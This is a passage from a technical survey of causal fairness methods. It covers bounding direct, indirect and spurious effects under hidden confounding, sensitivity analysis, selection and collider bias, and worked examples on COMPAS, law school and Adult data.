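2. Discard the graphs that conflict with background knowledge.
3. For each remaining graph, repeatedly draw a distribution for the hidden variables and a set of equations that fit the data. Compute the fairness measure for each draw.
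4. Pool the draws from all the graphs and report the interval that contains the middle 95%.

The third step is feasible because hidden variables need only a limited number of values. Rho and colleagues prove that, for categorical data, d + 1 values are enough to reproduce both the observed distribution and the true value of the measure. Here d is the number of possible combinations of values for the variables that hidden causes link and those variables' parents. If there are four such variables, parents included, and each is yes-or-no, 2⁴ + 1 = 17 values are enough.

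In a simulation with 50,000 records of four such variables, the intervals contained the true direct, indirect and spurious effects. The researchers then analysed COMPAS, with a risk score above 5 as the outcome and charge degree and prior offences as the other variables. The table shows the intervals for effects that their graphs did not constrain to be zero. The direct effect of age is the effect of treating people over 30 as if they were under 30, while the other age effects are measured from under 30 to over 30.

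| Attribute | Effect | 95% interval | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Spurious | 0.235 to 0.277 | 0.042 |
| Age | Direct | 0.033 to 0.451 | 0.418 |
| Age | Indirect | −0.111 to −0.035 | 0.076 |
| Age | Spurious | −0.261 to 0.316 | 0.577 |
| Sex | Indirect | −0.020 to 0.166 | 0.185 |
| Sex | Spurious | −0.128 to 0.152 | 0.281 |

(The paper's text gives a width of 0.417 for the spurious effect of age, which doesn't match its own table.)

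Rho and colleagues allowed hidden common causes wherever the class permitted them, and their final graph has no directed path from race to the score. The spurious effect of race therefore equals the raw gap of 0.254, and its interval is narrow because it reflects only sampling error. The same graph makes COMPAS counterfactually fair with respect to race by definition, whereas LD3 found a direct effect of race on the score. Rho and colleagues still regard the spurious effect as unfair, because an algorithm might infer where a defendant lives.

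Some intervals for individual counterfactuals exclude zero. For women charged with a misdemeanour who had at most two prior offences, being male would have raised the chance of a high score by 0.079 to 0.474. For women charged with a felony who had more than two prior offences, being male would have lowered the chance by 0.020 to 0.408. So if the graph is right, the data can support a finding of unfairness despite hidden causes, though the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

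Background knowledge left only one graph for each attribute, so the interval widths do not reflect uncertainty about the graph. If several graphs remain, the method weights them equally, and the middle 95% can leave out the true one, as it can in CF-GU. Where the data are consistent with more than one value of the measure, the interval also depends on the prior distribution. The researchers suggest approximating the worst case with the smallest and largest draws, which would be safer for an audit.

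### How strong would the hidden cause have to be?

Another approach keeps the graph fixed and limits the strength of the hidden causes. *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding* (Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues, 2019) represents a hidden common cause of two features as a correlation between their error terms.

In their law school example, race affects earlier grades and entrance test scores, and grades affect test scores. They first assume independent errors and train a predictor on the parts of the grades and test scores that the equations do not explain. They then assume the errors have correlation p, refit the equations and compute each student's counterfactual grades and test scores. They measure unfairness as the average squared change in the prediction. With more than two features, they search for the set of correlations below a chosen limit that causes the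 most unfairness. An analyst can also find the smallest correlation that would cause unacceptable unfairness and ask experts whether it is plausible.

On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly as p moved away from zero, then levelled off between about 0.1 and 0.9. The researchers suspect the early jump comes from a slightly wrong model rather than confounding. The pattern was similar in a 2014 survey of British health service staff, with race as the sensitive attribute and health as the outcome.

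In both datasets, ordinary models scored worse than the fair model at every level of confounding, whether or not they used race. But Kilbertus and colleagues measured the two kinds of model differently. For the ordinary models, they calculated how far the predictions were from the fair model's, rather than how much the predictions would change if race changed.

The tests also cover only hidden causes that link features to each other. These can be fairly harmless. If all the equations are linear, the unexplained parts of the scores stay counterfactually fair at any p, because the total effect of race on each score does not depend on p. A hidden cause shared by race and grades is more serious, because if it makes the estimated effect of race on grades wrong by δ, changing a student's race changes the "corrected" grade by δ.

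Later work bounds other fairness measures. *Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2023) bounds direct, indirect and spurious effects. *Auditing Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (2024) does not need to assume a limit on the strength of hidden causes, but it requires data from before and after a treatment became available.

### Records of people already stopped or admitted

Selection can create an association with A even when A has no hidden cause. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) discusses police who stop people to search for drugs. In the stop records, race and drug possession may be associated because race affects possession, but the association may also come from the path race → stopped ← H → drugs, where H is an unrecorded variable.

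For example, suppose that 20 of every 100 people in each racial group behave suspiciously. Half of those 20 carry drugs, and nobody else does. The police stop everyone who behaves suspiciously and half of the other minority members. Per 100 people in each group, they find drugs on 10 of the 20 majority members they stop (50%) and 10 of the 60 minority members they stop (17%). Race and possession are associated in the stop records, although possession is equally common in both groups.

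FCI can allow for selection, but according to *A Characterization of Markov Equivalence Classes for Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2012), an arrow from A to B then means only, roughly, that A affects either B or a hidden selection variable. In the police example, the correct ancestral graph contains race → drugs even though race affects only who is stopped.

Selection can also hide discrimination. Race may affect which encounters appear in police records. If officers detain members of a minority for trivial reasons, the additional peaceful encounters lower the share that end in violence. *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (Zhao, Keele and colleagues, 2020) concludes from a reanalysis that estimates that ignore this selection may severely understate the racial disparity in police violence.

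Selection is a particular problem for counterfactuals. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness*, by Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, examines models with independent noise and ancestral closure, which imply that the men in a dataset would on average have looked like the women in it had they been born female. This is plausible for a whole population, because sex at birth is close to random, but less so for law school applicants, because some of the men might not have applied if they had been women.

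The authors derive a test. A model of this kind can give correct counterfactuals only if no woman's chance of being in the dataset, given her other attributes, exceeds the inclusion rate for women divided by the rate for men. Women make up 33% of the Adult records but 50.9% of the population, so the limit is

$$\frac{0.33/0.509}{0.67/0.491} = 0.475$$

Adult includes everyone in the underlying census records who met fixed rules, such as working more than zero hours. A woman who met the rules therefore had a probability of 1 of being included, well above the limit, so no such model can give the right counterfactuals. CF-GU's finding of discrimination against women in Adult relies on such a model.

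The limits are 0.421 for the German credit data and 0.789 for the law school data. (The paper's main table gives 0.753 for the law school data, but the calculation in its appendix gives 0.789.) The paper doesn't show that either dataset exceeds its limit, but it warns that passing the test is not good evidence for a model. It proves that a predictor that is counterfactually fair under such a model satisfies demographic parity in the selected data. The paper argues that if the model's counterfactuals are wrong, this is the only guarantee it provides.

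### Conditioning on an effect during an audit

An auditor can also introduce selection by comparing people who have the same value of a collider. *Assessing Classifier Fairness with Collider Bias* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) considers an auditor who can query a model but cannot see its training data. A simple test is to change a person's race, keep the other inputs fixed and check whether the prediction changes.

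In their example, a model predicts salary from race, education and suburb, where suburb is an effect of both race and salary. The model predicts a high salary for everyone in suburb A and a low one for everyone in suburb B, so the test finds no discrimination. But among equally educated people, the model predicts a high salary for two-thirds of white people and one-third of black people.

One proposed method conditions only on the causes of salary and averages over the other inputs. In simulations, leaving out a collider reduced the error in the estimated direct effect from about 0.15 to 0.07. The method was also tested on the Adult dataset, with an artificial suburb variable added, by auditing a decision tree on 1% of the records. It found 72% of the discriminatory cases, compared with 56% for the simple test, and 99% of the cases it flagged were correct, compared with 80%. For a neural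 network, the share of cases found rose only from 68% to 69%.

Their averaging formula wrongly weights each suburb by its overall frequency. In the salary example, this gives a rate of one-half for both races, so it also misses the disparity. The weights should be each suburb's frequency among people of the same race and education, which an auditor may not know.

It also matters whether the audit concerns salaries or the model. Suburb is a collider for actual salary but a cause of the model's prediction, because the model uses it as an input. If the auditor wants to know whether the model uses race directly, the simple test correctly shows that it does not.

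Xu and colleagues also show that, as with LD3, hidden variables do not bias the controlled direct effect if the auditor conditions on all the direct causes of the outcome.

### Which conclusions survive

Conclusions about demographic parity still hold when there are hidden common causes or selection bias, because a parity gap is a fact about the people in the records, whatever caused it. Under selection, however, a model that satisfies demographic parity on the records may not satisfy it for people who were never stopped, hired or admitted.

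Even with hidden common causes and selection, a missing edge between A and the decision is evidence against a direct effect. If faithfulness holds, a direct effect would keep the two dependent no matter what the analyst or the selection process conditioned on. An edge between them is weaker evidence for a direct effect, because a hidden common cause or selection can also produce it.

Analysts who suspect hidden common causes should use a PAG instead of a CPDAG to find the non-descendants of A when selecting inputs. A variable that the CPDAG shows as a definite descendant of A may not be one, because the CPDAG can show an arrow out of A where there is only a hidden common cause.

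Hidden common causes weaken the justification for numerical estimates of total effects the most. IDA, the penalties for interventional fairness and CF-GU all assume that there are no hidden common causes. When that assumption fails, reporting the full range of estimates over an equivalence class does not solve the problem, because the true effect can lie outside the range, as it can for the lender.
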